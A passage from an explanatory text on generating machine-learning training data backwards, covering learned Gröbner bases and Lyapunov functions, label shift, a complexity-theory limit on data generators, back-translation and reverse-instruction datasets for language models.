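General algorithms exist for solving systems of polynomial equations, but they can take impossibly long. They find a Gröbner basis, the more convenient equivalent set of polynomials described earlier. Kera, Ishihara and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases*, wanted to train a transformer to find the basis directly. To generate the training data backwards, they needed a way to sample random Gröbner bases and a way to scramble them into ordinary-looking equations. Mathematicians had studied neither problem, because they had always been interested in getting from the equations to the basis.

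Kera and colleagues restricted themselves to systems with finitely many solutions. Apart from special cases, the basis then consists of one polynomial in the last variable alone and, for each other variable, a polynomial that expresses it through the last. A small example is

y² − 3y + 2 and x − y − 1.

Setting the first polynomial to zero gives y = 1 or y = 2, and the second then gives x = 2 or x = 3. Bases of this kind are easy to sample, because random polynomials form a valid one as long as the polynomial in the last variable alone has the highest degree.

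The scrambling adds multiples of some polynomials to others and shuffles their order. In the example, adding x times the second polynomial to the first gives

x² − xy + y² − x − 3y + 2.

Adding y times this new polynomial to x − y − 1 gives

x²y − xy² + y³ − xy − 3y² + x + y − 1.

These two polynomials become the training input, and the original pair is the output. Subtraction can undo each addition, so the scrambling doesn't change the solutions. Kera and colleagues write the whole operation as F = U₁PU₂G, where G is the basis, the matrix P shuffles the polynomials, and the matrices U₁ and U₂ do the additions.

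Generating 1,000 five-variable examples backwards took about eight seconds. Computing the bases of the same systems forwards took 164 seconds with the fastest algorithm tested and over 1,300 with the other two. Sampling random equations would also have produced poor data. A random system with more equations than variables usually has no solution, and its Gröbner basis is then just the number 1.

After training on a million examples, the transformer found the exact basis for 93.7% of two-variable test systems and 86.5% of five-variable ones when the coefficients were fractions. The five-variable systems were much sparser, to keep the inputs short, so these figures do not show the effect of the number of variables alone. With arithmetic modulo 31, in which numbers wrap around to zero after 30, accuracy on five-variable systems fell to 28.6%. The predictions still contained the right terms in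 77.9% of cases, so most errors were again in the coefficients.

All these tests used the same generator as the training data. Kera and colleagues suggest training a transformer for the class of systems a user cares about, and do not expect one to become an efficient tool for Gröbner bases in general. Kambe, Maeda and Vaccon have since proved, in *Geometric Generality of Transformer-Based Gröbner Basis Computation* (2025), that the generator covers a sufficiently general range of examples. But a generator with wide coverage can still produce some kinds of system far more often than others.

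Malhou, Perret and Lauter (2025) found in *HATSolver* that this matters in practice. They varied the density of the scrambling, meaning the share of non-zero entries in U₂. A network trained at 90% density solved 33.9% of test systems at that density, but only 13% to 15% at densities of 40% or less. Training on a range of densities, and moving gradually from easy systems to hard ones, worked much better. With 13 variables and arithmetic modulo 7, a network trained this way found the right basis for 47% to 61% of systems, in about five minutes or less. Two conventional programs finished only 5% to 34% of the same systems within two hours. But when those programs finish, their answer is right, while the network returns a wrong basis about half the time.

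### Why the verifier matters

A method that fails on nine systems out of ten can still be useful if a program detects the failures. For polynomial systems, Alfarano and colleagues used a verifier that tries to write both V, minus a small positive polynomial, and −∇V · f as sums of squares. If it succeeds, the conditions hold for all states. Checking a given V is much faster than searching for one. Their sum-of-squares solver took an average of 935 seconds on a random system, while the transformer and verifier together took 14 seconds to produce and check 50 candidates.

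Sometimes a person can do the check. Mathematicians proved in 2011 that the system

x′ = −x + xy
y′ = −y

is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. A transformer trained on non-polynomial data proposed V = ln(1 + 5x²) + y², which resembles a function already known from the literature. Multiplying its rate of change by 1 + 5x², which is always positive, gives

−5x² − 5x²y² − 5(x − xy)² − 2y².

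Every term is a square with a minus sign, so V never increases. The reader can check this without knowing how the transformer arrived at the formula.

Fair scoring also requires the verifier, because a stable system can have infinitely many Lyapunov functions. For example, if x and y decay at the same rate, ax² + by² works for any positive a and b.

In trials on functions known to be correct, the verifiers never rejected one, but they failed to finish within ten minutes on 10% to 17% of them. Alfarano and colleagues counted unfinished checks as failures, so their scores may be too low. The evidence is weaker for non-polynomial systems, where the score of 12.7% rests on a numerical search for violations, which could miss one. A stricter program, which proves that the conditions hold but only within a chosen distance of the equilibrium, confirmed solutions for 8.3% of the systems. Most of the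 difference came from checks that ran out of time, but in trials on random systems the program also found that about 2% of the proposed functions were wrong.

With a verifier, a model can produce forward examples that no solver could produce. Alfarano and colleagues trained the transformer on its own verified answers to newly solved systems, a procedure called expert iteration. Adding 1,000 of these pairs raised the score on fresh random systems from 11.7% to 13.5% for two or three equations, and from 9.6% to 11.9% for up to five. Using 5,000 brought no further gain on random systems and cut the score on the solver-made Lyapunov test from 84% to 72%. The gains may have stopped so soon because the new pairs come only from systems the model can already solve.

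Fu and colleagues get past this limit by adding a search. When all of their language model's proposals fail, a program adds, removes or swaps terms until it finds a function that passes, and that function joins the training data. *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a transformer that proposes functions. Throughout training, another program checks these functions by searching for states in which they break the conditions.

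Gröbner bases lack such a quick check, because it is hard to rule out that a proposed basis misses some solutions of the original equations. Kera, Pelleriti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational Algebra with Attention* that full verification requires computing the Gröbner basis anyway, which cancels any time saved.

Kera and colleagues therefore stopped using the network to produce the answer. They turned to border bases, a generalisation of Gröbner bases for systems with finitely many solutions. An exact algorithm computes these by testing many candidate polynomials and discarding most of them, and the network predicts which candidates are worth testing. To train it, they constructed varied systems backwards from border bases, ran the exact algorithm on them and recorded which candidates it had needed. The algorithm accepts only a fixed number of predictions before it returns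 to testing every candidate. Good predictions made it up to 3.5 times faster, and bad ones can waste time but cannot make the final answer wrong.

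## Why do backward-made examples misrepresent the real problem?

A backward-generated dataset can misrepresent the task even when every label is correct. This is how a network could solve 99.7% of backward integration problems but only 27.5% of forward ones. The outputs may occur in the wrong proportions, the construction step may never produce some inputs, or the data may record only one of several correct outputs for an input. These faults need different remedies.

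### What a perfectly trained model learns

Suppose a generator draws each output y with probability q(y) and then constructs an input x with probability k(x|y), meaning the probability of x given y. Standard training adjusts the model to give the recorded outputs as high a probability as possible. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the model's probability for y ends up matching how often the generator pairs y with x:

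q(y) k(x|y) / Σ q(y′) k(x|y′),

where the sum runs over every output y′ that the generator can draw. The developer wants p(y|x) instead, the probability that y is the right output for x in real use.

The thrown ball from earlier shows how generated examples can differ from the real problem. Suppose a low throw and a high throw are equally likely to land at 13 metres, but the sampler draws low throws three times as often. For a ball that landed at 13 metres, a perfectly trained network will put the probability of a low throw at 75%. If real throwers have no preference, it should be 50%.

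For a given x, the network's answer is right if q(y)k(x|y) is proportional to p(y|x) across all outputs and positive for at least one. Drawing outputs at their real frequencies and constructing inputs exactly as they arise in reality can achieve this. The condition also holds if x has only one correct output, the construction step makes no mistakes and the generator can produce x, because the sum then has a single non-zero term. Finding the roots of a polynomial is one such task.

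When each input has a single correct answer, how often each kind of input appears in the training data should make no difference to a perfectly trained model. But real networks have limited capacity and data, and they learn common kinds of input better than rare ones.

### Outputs in the wrong proportions

Wrong output frequencies matter most when the input leaves real doubt about the output, as it usually does for a model that looks for flaws in other models' work. A developer who makes flawed answers by damaging sound ones naturally ends up with equal numbers of each, but flawed answers may be much rarer in real use.

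Take a classifier that catches 90% of flawed items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. This is how it would do on 10,000 items:

| | Half are flawed | 2% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items | 5,000 | 200 |
| Flawed items caught | 4,500 | 180 |
| Sound items wrongly flagged | 500 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 16% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. When flaws are rare, even a small error rate on the many sound items produces more false alarms than correct ones. Accuracy is a poor guide because the classifier is right about 90% of items in both columns, while a program that calls everything sound would score 98% in the second column and catch no flaws.

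Statisticians call this prior shift or label shift. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) defines it as a change in how common each class is, while the examples within each class stay the same. The standard correction weights each class by its real frequency divided by its frequency in the training data. Here flawed examples get a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and sound ones 0.98/0.5 = 1.96, so a sound example counts 49 times as much as a flawed one.

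A developer can also leave the training unchanged and correct the model's probabilities afterwards. If the model gives a 90% chance of a flaw, the odds are 9 to 1. Dividing them by 49 gives odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. The uncorrected probability has to reach 98% for the corrected one to reach 50%.

This makes the probabilities accurate but does not help the model tell flawed items from sound ones. At the lower rate of flaws, a classifier that still caught 90% of flawed items could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of sound ones if 90% of its alarms were to be right. A developer can get closer to that by raising the threshold for an alarm, but the classifier will usually miss more flaws.

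The correction also requires knowing the real frequency, which can change after training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, when a diagnostic classifier should assign the disease a higher probability for the same symptoms. The model's original probabilities must also be reliable, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident.

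The most doubtful assumption behind backward-made data is that each class contains the same kinds of examples in training as in real use. Suppose real flaws are subtler than planted ones, and the classifier catches only 60% of them, or 120 of the 200. It would still raise 980 false alarms, so only 11% of its alarms would be right. Weighting the two classes cannot correct this, because the mismatch is within the flawed class.

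Developers sometimes skew the frequencies in their training data on purpose. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) explains that drawing a simulator's settings at their real frequencies trains a network to give the right probabilities for every possible observation. But a scientist often cares about a single observation, and most of those simulations don't resemble it. The method therefore trains the network on one batch of simulations, uses the result to choose settings more relevant to that observation for the next batch, and repeats.

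The scientist knows exactly how this skewed the frequencies and can therefore undo the effect. *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2019) multiplies the network's estimate by the ratio of sampled to real frequencies before comparing it with the training data. The network's estimate before this multiplication then converges on the true probabilities. For the ball, this would turn 75% back into 50%.

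### Inputs the construction never reaches

Reweighting cannot correct for an input that the generator never produces, because zero times any weight is still zero. Both the numerator and the denominator of the formula are zero for that input, so the training data do not determine what the model should answer. Whether the model answers correctly depends on how well it generalises.

Some gaps are easy to find and close. The polynomial generator described earlier draws roots between −10 and 10, so it never produces a polynomial with a root at 12, but its developer could widen the range. Other gaps can make the problem easier without anyone noticing. Suppose the task is to decide whether a network of points contains a group of a given size in which every point is connected to every other. This is very hard in general. A generator might happen to produce only planar networks, which can be drawn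 on a flat page without lines crossing. These never contain such a group of more than four points, so a model could do well on them while learning little about the general problem.

In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove that some gaps of this kind are unavoidable. Their theorem needs some definitions from complexity theory:

- An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
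- *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, called a certificate, that a program can check in polynomial time.
- *coNP* is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate.
- A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

A standard example is 3-SAT, where the input is a list of conditions such as "a is true or b is false or c is true", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. A choice that works is a short certificate for "yes". Nobody knows a way to give every "no" a short certificate, and most researchers believe there isn't one (the assumption NP ≠ coNP).

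Backward generation makes "yes" examples of 3-SAT easily, because the program can pick the values of the variables first and then write random conditions that they satisfy. For a "no" example, it has to build in a contradiction. It could include all eight conditions on a, b and c, one for each combination of true and false, because any choice of values breaks one of them. Even if the program added other conditions and shuffled the list, a model could score well by looking for these groups of eight. Other contradictions are harder to spot, but if NP ≠ coNP, every polynomial-time generator of unsatisfiable lists misses some of them.

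The theorem covers every NP-hard yes-or-no problem. If NP ≠ coNP, no polynomial-time generator of correctly labelled examples can produce every instance, and the instances it does produce form an easier problem. The proof is short:

1. A generator is a program that uses random bits, like coin flips, to produce an example and its label. Because it runs in polynomial time, it can use only a limited number of bits.
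2. Keep the bits that led to a particular example. Anyone who runs the program again with the same bits will get the same example and the same label.
3. The bits are therefore a short certificate for the label, whether it is "yes" or "no". So the task of labelling this generator's examples belongs to both NP and coNP.
4. If an NP-hard problem belonged to both classes, NP and coNP would be equal. Under the assumption that they differ, the generator's examples cannot make up the whole problem.

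The model's input never includes the random bits, so the certificate doesn't help it directly. "Easier" means only that the task is not NP-hard, and it may still be very difficult.

The theorem applies to any efficient program that produces labelled examples, not only to backward generation. A slow solver can label any instance, but not quickly enough to produce the millions that training usually needs. Yehuda and colleagues argue that using a solver to label a few examples and then making many random variations of them does not avoid the problem either.

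In the worst case, the data are trivially easy to classify. Yehuda and colleagues construct an NP-hard set of strings, L₁, for which any polynomial-time program's chance of producing a member shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. They then define a new problem by adding one bit to the front of each string. The answer is "yes" if the first bit is 0 and the rest is in L₁, or if the first bit is 1 and the rest is not in L₁. Because long generated strings are almost never in L₁, the first bit almost always gives the answer.

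Since an efficient generator almost never produces a member of L₁, nearly all of its "yes" examples start with 1 and nearly all of its "no" examples start with 0. A model can therefore predict the answer from the first bit. But when the input is a 0 followed by an arbitrary string, solving the problem still requires deciding whether that string is in L₁, which is NP-hard. This problem is artificial, but Yehuda and colleagues suspect that many natural problems have a milder form of the same defect.

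The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time, was refuted in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that NP ≠ coNP still stands as an unproved assumption because the new algorithm is far slower than polynomial. The related question of P versus NP was still open a month later, according to the same blog's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

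### An experiment with database queries

Yehuda and colleagues also trained networks on an NP-complete problem from database theory (one that is both NP-hard and in NP). A query retrieves the database entries that meet certain conditions, and the task is to decide whether one query's results always include another's. For example, the results of a query for all rows of a table always include the results of a query for rows whose first two entries match.

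To avoid obvious label leaks, they drew pairs of queries from a distribution in which about half the answers were "yes" and the "yes" and "no" pairs had the same structure. A theorem prover labelled a small set of these pairs. A program then made 99 more examples from each by applying random changes that could not alter the answer, such as adding another condition to the narrower query. Strictly speaking, this is data augmentation rather than backward generation, but its labels are also correct by construction.

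After training on 15 million examples, the networks were right on 94.2% of 500,000 new pairs that the same procedure had made from newly labelled queries. Yehuda and colleagues then ran two out-of-distribution tests, using a solver to find every answer. The first contained all 537 million possible pairs in which each query had two conditions. Accuracy was lower on this test, even though always answering "no" would have been right more than 90% of the time. The second contained 250,000 pairs of long queries from the original balanced distribution, without the random changes, and accuracy was lower still.

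The 94.2% figure was therefore a poor guide to how the networks would do on the wider problem. But the experiment does not show that the theorem explains the networks' failures. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, and a solver labeled all the two-condition pairs. The networks probably failed on those pairs because they had learned regularities of the altered data. The long queries were at or beyond the upper end of the training range, so their length may also have contributed to the failures on them.

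### What the theorem leaves open

A developer may not need to solve every instance of an NP-hard problem. Yehuda and colleagues give the example of matching two images when one may be stretched or distorted, which is NP-complete in general, although machine learning does very well at computer vision. The theorem does not show how many instances a generator misses or whether they ever come up in practice, and missing them is harmless if they never do.

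The theorem also requires every label to be correct. A program that draws random 3-SAT problems and guesses the answers can produce every instance, but many of its labels will be wrong. The theorem does not cover training methods that need no labels, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts.

The result does not apply to judging an essay or detecting a lie, because these are not formal yes-or-no problems with a definite answer for every string. A generator for such a task may well miss important cases, but that has to be shown by other means. Applying the result to the other uses of backward generation described so far requires similar care. Finding a Lyapunov function, for instance, means producing a formula rather than answering yes or no.

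### Several correct outputs

Some inputs, such as a function to be integrated or a stable system, have several correct outputs, and backward generation records whichever one the sampler drew. In principle this does no harm, because a perfectly trained model spreads its probability over the outputs that the generator pairs with the input, and all of them are correct.

With limited data, the model may waste effort learning which correct output the generator tends to record. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for a learner that sees one correct answer per question. Suppose ten questions each have two correct answers. For each question, someone who always answers correctly might always give the first answer, always give the second, or choose between them at random with equal odds. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns of behaviour,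 all with perfect scores. Imitating a particular pattern requires much more information than learning which answers are correct.

Joshi and colleagues prove that standard training, which tries to imitate the demonstrator, can fail in simple cases even when the rule for correctness is easy to learn. Their alternative method starts from a list of possible rules, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, regardless of how many correct answers each question has. They assume nothing in this theoretical result about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

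In some cases, no method can learn from seeing only one correct answer per problem. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares learners that see all the correct answers, learners that see one, and learners that propose an answer and find out whether it is correct. Backward generation provides one correct answer per problem, and a verifier can check the answers a learner proposes.

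One example has only three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3. Under one kind of rule, 1 is correct for every question, and so is either 2 or 3, with no pattern to which. Under the alternative rule, 2 and 3 are correct for every question and 1 never is. If the generator never draws 1, the data consist of 2s and 3s in either case. A learner that knew which kind of rule applied could always be right by answering 1 in the first case or 2 in the second. It can't work out which applies from any amount of this data, but it could by checking the answer 1 once.

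A verifier can therefore help during training as well as afterwards. Even when single answers are enough to learn from, the learner may need far more examples than it would with complete lists of correct answers or feedback on proposed ones. If each question has up to three correct answers, halving the error rate can take about eight times as many single-answer examples in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the same problems, it would take about twice as many examples with complete lists or feedback.

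Letting the model give more than one answer can help too. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) considers demonstrators who are not always right. Halving the learner's shortfall relative to the demonstrator takes about four times as many examples in the worst case if the learner has one attempt per question, but about twice as many if it has two or more and only the best counts. This could matter for weak construction steps, where the recorded output may be wrong, but in practice something still has to pick the best attempt.

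Sometimes the developer can remove the ambiguity before training. For integrals, the developer can omit the constant of integration and write every result in the same standard form, which leaves the network less arbitrary variation to learn. Lyapunov functions have no equally obvious standard form, so checking candidates is the better remedy.

### Varied generators and independent tests

Combining generators helps if they miss different kinds of problems. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* uses backward generation alongside forward generation because backward generation can keep the difficult problems that forward generation loses. Its round-trip check could easily discard those problems, since a failed match may mean only that the model made a mistake. So when the check fails, the model revises its reasoning and tries again before the problem is discarded.

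For an NP-hard problem, a mixture of efficient generators still leaves gaps, because a program that picks one of them at random is itself an efficient generator and the theorem applies to it too. Examples from a slow solver or from real use can fill some of the gaps, and a small number may be enough. For barrier functions, 300 solver-made examples greatly improved the results.

To find out whether any of this has worked, the developer needs a test that does not come from the training generator. The test can be much smaller than the training set. With 250 independently labelled cases, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Rare flaws require a larger test. If 2% of items are flawed, 250 random items will contain about five flaws, too few to measure what share of them the model catches. Finding about a hundred flaws would take around 5,000 items, each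 labelled by someone who can recognise a flaw without relying on the model.

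## How does it work when a language model writes the inputs?

A language model can write inputs for tasks where they can't be calculated exactly, but an input may not fit the output it was written from. How much a mismatch matters depends on what the model being trained has to learn from the pair.

### Back-translation

Text in a single language is much easier to find than translated pairs. For their English–German experiments, Sennrich and colleagues had 4.2 million translated pairs and 160 million German news sentences without translations. They used the reverse translation system described earlier to translate some of these sentences into English, then added the resulting pairs to the training data. This method, known as *back-translation*, raised BLEU by 2.8 to 3.4 points for English to German and by about 3.6 points for German to English.

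Much of the benefit came from using an attempted English translation as the input. When the researchers replaced it with one placeholder word, a single system gained only 0.4 to 0.5 points. Placeholder examples can teach a network what German looks like but not how to translate, and when there were too many of them, the network began to ignore the English.

Errors in the input do less harm than errors in the output because the loss function rewards the network for giving the recorded output a high probability. An English-to-German system trained on bad German translations learns to write bad German, but if the mistakes are in the English, it learns to write good German in response to flawed English, which it will seldom receive in use. Sennrich and colleagues therefore expected errors to harm back-translation less than self-training, in which a system learns from machine-produced outputs.

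This protection works better against scattered errors than consistent ones. If the reverse system always omitted a certain word when translating into English, the new system would learn to insert that word where nothing in the English corresponds to it.

Noisy inputs can be better than clean ones. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov and colleagues (2018) added 24 million back-translated sentences to 5.2 million real English–German pairs and varied how the reverse system chose its English words. The table gives average BLEU over five test sets.

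| How the system produced the English | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No back-translated data | 31.0 |
| Beam search, which looks for the most probable translation | 31.8 |
| Random choice among the ten likeliest next words | 32.9 |
| Random choice among all words, by probability | 33.5 |
| Beam search, then random damage | 33.4 |

The random damage deleted about a tenth of the words, replaced another tenth with blanks and shuffled the rest by up to three places. Random sampling also produced translation errors. One German sentence means that competing ideas of fairness underlie more than just the political debate. The randomly sampled English began with "Mr President", which is not in the German. It also reversed the relationship by having the ideas rest on the debate, an error that beam search made too.

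Edunov and colleagues think beam search does worse because it always prefers the most likely wording. The resulting English is less varied than real English, so the network quickly fits it and then has little left to learn. *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) supports the idea that variety helps more than mistakes do. Unrestricted sampling sometimes added an unrelated sentence, and limiting the choice of words stopped this and improved the translations. But variety in wording can't be the full explanation, because deleting and shuffling words worked about as well as unrestricted sampling in the 2018 experiments. Training on damaged inputs may also make a network less dependent on exact wording.

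A network can tolerate only so much error. With only 80,000 real pairs to train on, the reverse system was poor, and beam search gave better results than sampling. The translations already contained so many mistakes that the extra noise from sampling hid what was left of the meaning.

Edunov and colleagues also compared machine-made inputs with human-made ones. They started with 640,000 real pairs and added several million German sentences, paired either with their human-made English counterparts or with back-translations. The back-translated version achieved 83% of the gain from real pairs on a news test and 67% on a test of mixed text.

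### Writing a text from a list of facts

In translation, the network learns a good deal from the German alone, such as grammar and natural phrasing. It can learn much less from a list of facts alone, so mismatches between texts and facts should do more damage when the task is to extract facts. Josifoski and colleagues worked on a strict version of this task, in which a model must list every fact in a text as a triple of subject, relation and object, using only the names in a catalogue of 2.7 million Wikidata entities and 888 relations. Language models failed at this because they did not know the catalogue's names, but they don't need to know the catalogue to turn a list of triples into a sentence.

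The researchers first had to choose facts that belong together, because facts drawn at random from Wikidata would be unrelated and no one would put them in the same paragraph. Their program treats Wikidata as a network in which each fact links two entities. It starts from one entity or fact and moves to neighbouring ones, strongly favouring entities it has already used, and collects about three facts on average.

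A plain walk of this kind would keep passing through a few well-connected entities, such as large countries. So after every 20,000 sets, the program raises the probability of choosing entities and relations that have been rare so far. It also alternates between rare entities and rare relations as starting points. In REBEL, the largest earlier dataset for the task, half of the relations occurred 34 times or fewer. In the new training data, every relation occurred at least 65 times and the median was 1,380.

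One OpenAI model then wrote texts for 1.8 million training examples. A second model, which followed the lists more closely, wrote 50,000 test examples. A simple case starts with two facts:

- (Samsung Galaxy Xcover 3; operating system; Android)
- (Samsung Galaxy Xcover 3; manufacturer; Samsung Electronics)

The second model described the phone as "a smartphone manufactured by Samsung Electronics that runs on the Android operating system". For training or testing, this sentence becomes the input and the two triples become the correct output. The match is close but not perfect, because neither triple records that the device is a smartphone.

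Other texts matched their facts less well. Given only the fact that the Cleveland Cavaliers play in the National Basketball Association, the first model wrote a text that also gave the team's city, conference and division. The second model was given a triple that links the River Hiz to Pix Brook by the relation "tributary", which Wikidata uses to list a river's tributaries. The triple means that the brook flows into the river, but the model wrote that the river flows into the brook. If the generating model made this mistake every time, a model trained on its texts would learn the wrong direction.

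The error rates given earlier from the human check apply to the model that wrote the test set. The model that wrote the training set did worse. About 43% of the facts in its texts were not on the list, and 30% of the listed facts were missing from the texts. The unlisted facts teach a network to overlook information, and the missing ones teach it to make facts up.

Josifoski and colleagues trained two 220-million-parameter networks of the same design, one on REBEL and the other on the generated data. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of reported facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that the network reports. "All facts" pools every fact in the test, so common relations dominate, while "average relation" counts each relation equally.

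| Test | Trained on REBEL | Trained on generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Generated texts, all facts | 34.6 | 91.4 |
| Generated texts, average relation | 13.9 | 93.1 |
| Hand-labelled Wikipedia texts, all facts | 62.2 | 48.1 |
| Hand-labelled Wikipedia texts, average relation | 33.3 | 33.1 |

The large gains in the first two rows were measured on test data from the same sampling program as the training data. On 360 human-written passages that the researchers labelled by hand, the network trained on generated data did no better than the one trained on REBEL on the average relation, and clearly worse overall. A network with 770 million parameters did better, scoring 61.3 overall and 51.0 on the average relation. But the researchers didn't train a network of that size on REBEL, so it is unclear how much the generated data contributed.

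They give two reasons for the weak results on human text. A few common relations dominate the hand-labelled passages, which favours a network trained on REBEL. Human writers also include information that the catalogue cannot express, such as "He plays the guitar" where nothing identifies the man. The generator starts from catalogue facts, so it isn't designed to produce such texts, and a network trained on its data may force the information into a triple. The researchers suggest adding examples of this kind, but they did not test the explanation. The unlisted facts in the training texts should already have given the network some training in leaving information out.

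### Writing a request for an existing text

Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly by training it on requests paired with good answers. Writing these pairs by hand is slow, but the web is full of explanations, recipes and reviews that could serve as answers. In 2023, two groups had the idea of using a human-written text as the answer and having a model write the request.

In *LongForm*, Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) call this *reverse instructions*. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia and 10,000 from a large collection of web pages. To keep the web passages varied, they grouped the pages by content and chose one from each of 10,000 groups. They showed each passage to GPT-3 and asked, "What kind of instruction could this be the answer to?" For a passage that praises pizza rolls dipped in ranch dressing and recommends mixing them into macaroni and cheese, GPT-3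 wrote the instruction "Describe your favorite snack food."

The resulting data worked well for long answers. A model with seven billion parameters trained on it scored 19.7 on METEOR, a measure of overlap with reference texts, across three kinds of writing task absent from its training data. The same base model scored 14.6 after training on Alpaca's data, in which a language model wrote both the requests and the answers. The LongForm data also included questions from Stack Exchange, how-to articles and older language tasks, so the comparison is not purely between human and machine answers. Adding reverse instructions to the data from older tasks raised the score from 13.6 to 19.9. Adding the Stack Exchange and how-to material instead raised it to 18.6, with fewer than half as many examples.

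Annotators judged 97 of 100 generated requests relevant to their passages. But a relevant passage can still be a poor answer to the request. Köksal and colleagues found that a news article, for example, may contain far more than its request calls for, and a model trained on such pairs can give long answers to simple questions. They added a length, such as a number of sentences, to some of the requests, which gives users more control over how long the answers are.

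The second group trained its own request writer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, began with 3,200 request–answer pairs written by people. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train a language model on the pairs in reverse, so that it predicts the request from the answer.
2. Use this model to write a request for each of 502,000 passages from the web.
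3. Train a second model on the original pairs in the normal direction, and have it rate each new pair from 1 to 5.
4. Train on the best-rated pairs together with the original ones, then use the improved model to rate all the pairs again.

The second round of rating kept 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total. One published example pairs a web page about diamond cuts with the request "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." For another passage, an advertisement for a sports coaching business, the model wrote a request in which the owner describes the business and asks what to include in materials for parents. The advertisement is an example of such material, so it is related to the request but doesn't give the advice the owner asked for.

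Without the rating step, adding more generated pairs didn't improve the model. An expert judged only 20% of 250 sampled pairs to be high quality. Li and colleagues blame both the generated requests and the web passages, many of which would be poor answers to any request. In back-translation, ordinary German sentences are the kind of output the new system should produce, but a random web page is often nothing like what an assistant should write. It can also be inaccurate or unhelpful even though a person wrote it.

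On the same sample, only about half of the pairs the rating model selected in the second round were of high quality, compared with 88% of those GPT-4 selected. But raising the share of good pairs from a fifth to a half was enough for training to help. The finished 65-billion-parameter model beat an older OpenAI model in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human-written pairs from the same source, won 71.8%.

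The researchers also labelled each original pair with the instruction "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" and each web pair with "Answer with knowledge from web search". A smaller model trained with these labels and given both at once during use had a win rate of 66.5%, compared with 60.0% for one trained and tested without them. The labels may help the model draw on web passages for content without copying their style.

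*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without the 3,200 starting pairs. It splits a collection of text into passages with question marks, which serve as questions, and passages without, which serve as answers. One model writes answers to the questions, and another writes questions for the answers. Each model then trains with the other's text as input and the original passage as the target. On one collection, this gave an average of 53.2% across four benchmarks. Versions that started from a small set of real pairs reached at most 50.8%, and training on all the real pairs gave 55.0%. The method still uses some machine-written targets, because a language model first tidies up the passages and the final training set also includes the generated answers.

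### Fitting real requests to documents

A model that invents requests may invent ones that few people would make. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) avoid this by reusing real requests. They collected about 21.5 million questions and requests from sources such as search engines, forums and chatbot logs. A small language model turned these into about 18 million templates by replacing the specific details in each request with gaps. A template might, for example, ask for a comparison of two things without naming them. The model also described the kind of document that could fill the gaps and supply an answer.

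To create training pairs, a search program looks for templates that suit a document. It compares the templates with five parts of the document as well as the whole, so that the requests don't all concern the opening paragraphs. Another small model fills in the chosen template and marks the passage that answers the request. It can add a few words, but at least 80% of the answer must come directly from the document. A judge then rates each pair from 1 to 5, and the program keeps those that score 4 or more. The answer is still mostly human text, but the program selects it to suit the request, which should reduce the problem of passages that are relevant but make poor answers.

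The published dataset contains over a billion pairs, enough to train a model from the beginning. The two methods from 2023 used generated pairs to adapt a model already trained on ordinary text, though some earlier projects had also used generated questions and answers in the first stage of training. Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on either ordinary documents or pairs made from them, with the same amount of text in each case. On MixEval, a test that combines questions from several benchmarks, training on pairs raised accuracy from 17.8% to 31.7% with a collection of 23 billion tokens and from 24.0% to 33.0% with one of 300 billion. The best of the other synthetic datasets made from the larger collection reached 27.1%.

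Part of the gain over ordinary documents probably comes from practice with the format, because the test consists of questions and the comparison model was not specifically trained to answer them. This matters less for the comparison with the other synthetic datasets, which also contained questions and answers. Patel and colleagues accept that ordinary training would probably make a model better at predicting the next word of a document, though they did not measure this. They also found that long templates with many gaps were hard to match and fill in.

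Variety is easier to confirm. Pairs made from the 300-billion-token collection used 4.3 million different templates, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of the pairs. But about half of the pairs came from templates based on a single dataset of search-engine questions, so the mix of requests still depends heavily on where the developers collected them. The judge's rating is also weak evidence that an answer is true, because an answer copied faithfully from a mistaken document can pass.

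### Starting from a class label

For a classifier, the output may be a single word, such as the topic of a news story or whether a review is positive. A developer can choose the label first and then prompt a language model to write a text that fits it. To train a detector of political bias, for instance, the prompt might be "Write a news article using harsh political language, a mocking tone and toxic commentary." The developer labels the result "biased" and uses a different prompt to generate texts for the other class.

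This leaves much more to the model than the methods above, where a German sentence or a list of facts determines most of what the input should contain. The label "biased" determines almost nothing about an article's subject, so the model has to supply the people, events and opinions itself. Divekar and Durrett (2024) report in *SYNTHESIZRR* that thousands of samples from the same prompt become repetitive, favour famous names and don't read like human writing. They may include too few kinds of text for a classifier to learn the task well.

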